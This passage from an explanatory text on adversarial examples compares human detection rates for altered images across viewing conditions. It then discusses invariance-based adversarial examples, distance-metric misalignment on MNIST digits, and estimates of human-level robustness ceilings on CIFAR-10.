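| Xu and colleagues | Compared the two side by side | 60.8% correct at 8 levels |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Saw one after the other, for a second each | 39% called different at 8 levels |
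| Zhao and colleagues | Judged single images | 27.4% identified at 8 levels |

Viewers notice the change less often as the original becomes harder to consult. The pictures and attacks also differed between conditions, so the table cannot show how much of the drop is due to the task. To measure that, someone would have to show viewers the same altered images under all four conditions.

There are good reasons to expect a large effect, though. A viewer who has the original can look for any difference, even one that leaves the picture looking natural. Anyone comparing the brightened Einstein photograph with the original, for example, would notice the change, but someone who saw it alone would have no reason to suspect one. A viewer with a single image can only look for something that seems wrong, such as grain on a smooth wall or an unlikely colour. Switching between the two images in the same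 place on the screen makes the comparison even easier, because the changed areas flicker.

A time limit, by contrast, makes changes harder to notice, because one second is enough to take in a scene but not to search it or zoom in. The blank between the two images also made Laidlaw and colleagues' viewers rely on memory, so the 39% is probably lower than the rate careful inspection would give.

Viewers in all these experiments knew that some images might be altered and were looking for alterations. Somebody scrolling through photographs with no reason for suspicion would presumably notice less, so the rates are a poor guide to what that person would see. The proportion of altered images also affects whether a faint oddity is worth reporting. When half the pictures are altered, a viewer has good reason to report one. If one picture in ten thousand were altered, most such reports would be false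 alarms, and a human moderator would soon learn to ignore faint oddities.

The right task depends on who might object to the change. The face experiment concerned people who alter their own photographs before posting them, so that others cannot use them to train an image generator. The owner has the original and may well compare the two, while everyone else sees only the posted version. A limit based on side-by-side comparison would keep the owner satisfied with the picture, but it would be stricter than needed to hide the change from strangers.

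The threshold also depends on the summary statistic. A median or average describes a typical viewer, but an attacker who must not be caught needs even the most observant viewer to miss the change. If each viewer independently has a 10% chance of noticing a change, the chance that at least one of 20 notices is 88%.

### When the change alters the label

When a perturbation budget is large enough to include pictures that people would label differently, a model that resists every change within the budget gives those pictures the original label, which is now wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call these cases invariance-based adversarial examples. The model is not sensitive enough to the change, whereas ordinary adversarial examples exploit too much sensitivity.

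Tramèr and colleagues took a handwritten digit, searched for a similar digit from another class, and changed the first towards the second within the budget. Human labellers assigned some of the altered digits to a different class, while adversarially trained and certified networks kept the original answer. The certificates correctly guaranteed that a network's answer was constant for every image within the budget, but that answer was wrong for the images whose class had changed.

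The problem follows from a mismatch between the distance measure and human labels. The two are aligned if, for every image, all images with the same label are closer than any image with a different label. Suppose instead that a 7 is closer to some 9 than to a noisy copy of itself that people still read as a 7. A budget that excludes the 9 also excludes the noisy 7, so the model may misclassify the noisy 7. If the budget includes the 9, a model that gives the same answer for every image within the budget gets the 9 wrong.

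Changing the measure can help, but as Tramèr and colleagues point out, finding a perfectly aligned one is as hard as solving the classification problem itself. With such a measure, a classifier could take one labelled example of each class and label every other image correctly by picking the closest example.

In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) found that ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 all place MNIST digits of other classes closer to a digit than noisy copies of it. He searched for the closest pairs of digits from different classes, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. A 3 and a 7 differed in only 63 pixels, and a 7 and a 9 were only 3.21 apart under ℓ2. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3, which the usual ℓ∞ budget for MNIST allows, gives an ℓ2 length of 8.4, so an ℓ2 ball around the 7 that includes this change also includes the 9.

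The 3% result from Sharif and colleagues is also less surprising given the 63 pixels. Changing 31 pixels, about as many as their participants saw altered, is enough to go halfway from that digit 3 to that digit 7.

ℓ∞ separates these pairs much better. The 7 and the 9 are 0.996 apart under ℓ∞, far outside a budget of 0.3. But a ball does not have to reach the other digit to cause trouble. The average of the two images is within 0.498 of both, so with a budget of 0.5 a fully robust model would have to label it both 7 and 9. Well before that point, the ball around the 7 may include images that most people would call a 9.

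A model can score well on a robustness test while making such errors, which Tramèr and colleagues attribute to features in standard datasets that predict the label too robustly. Suppose that images vary only in brightness, from 0 to 1, that people call anything above 0.3 "bright", and that the dataset contains only images at 0 and 1. A model that switches from "dark" to "bright" at 0.5 gets a perfect score with a budget of 0.4. A model that switches at 0.3, as people do, fails on the dark images because an attacker can raise them to 0.4. The model that disagrees with people therefore scores higher. Consistent with this, Tramèr and colleagues found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made networks worse on invariance-based ones.

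Digits change a great deal at these budgets, so the same problem may not arise with small changes to photographs. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) examined the problem for CIFAR-10 at the standard budget of 8 levels. Its best network kept 74% accuracy under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of networks of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data, and predicted that accuracy would level off near 90% regardless of the computing power used for training.

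They then showed people the AutoAttack images that had fooled their best network. From a small number of answers, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the altered images no longer matched their original labels. Of every 100 images, 26 fool the network. If people correctly label the other 74, 90% accuracy means they mislabel about 10 of those 26.

On this evidence, a CIFAR-10 network with 74% adversarial accuracy is about 16 points below human performance, although it is 26 points below a perfect score. AutoAttack selects changes that fool a network, so it produces images that mislead people only by accident. An attack designed to change the human label within 8 levels might find more of them, as happened with the digits.

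CIFAR-10 images are so small that it is hard to separate the effect of an attack from ordinary human error. In a pilot study in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026), five people viewed images with large changes designed to leave a network's answer unchanged. They could name one of the ten classes or answer "cannot tell". A control group of images had random noise of the same ℓ2 length.

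| ℓ2 length | Typical change, in levels | Correct, designed change | Correct, random noise | "Cannot tell", designed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 85% | 85% | 7% |
| 1 | 4.6 | 88% | 73% | 6% |
| 2.5 | 11.5 | 88% | 81% | 0% |
| 5 | 23 | 63% | 50% | 11% |
| 8 | 37 | 37% | 44% | 37% |
| 12 | 55 | 9% | 8% | 78% |
| 16 | 74 | 8% | 5% | 83% |

The network labelled every altered image correctly with near-total confidence, including those that people could no longer recognise. The largest changes far exceed any normal perturbation budget, so they show how much a network and a viewer can differ in what they recognise, but not what happens within that budget.

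The first three rows are more relevant to a budget of 8 levels, which allows an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74. People got 15% of the unaltered pictures wrong, so an accuracy near 90% on attacked images does not by itself show that the attack changed the labels. Showing that would require the same viewers to judge the original pictures too. Accuracy did not fall at a length of 1 or 2.5, but each figure is based on only 16 or 17 answers. Changes that preserve a network's answer are also less likely than AutoAttack's to push a picture towards another class. The pilot therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the 90% estimate.
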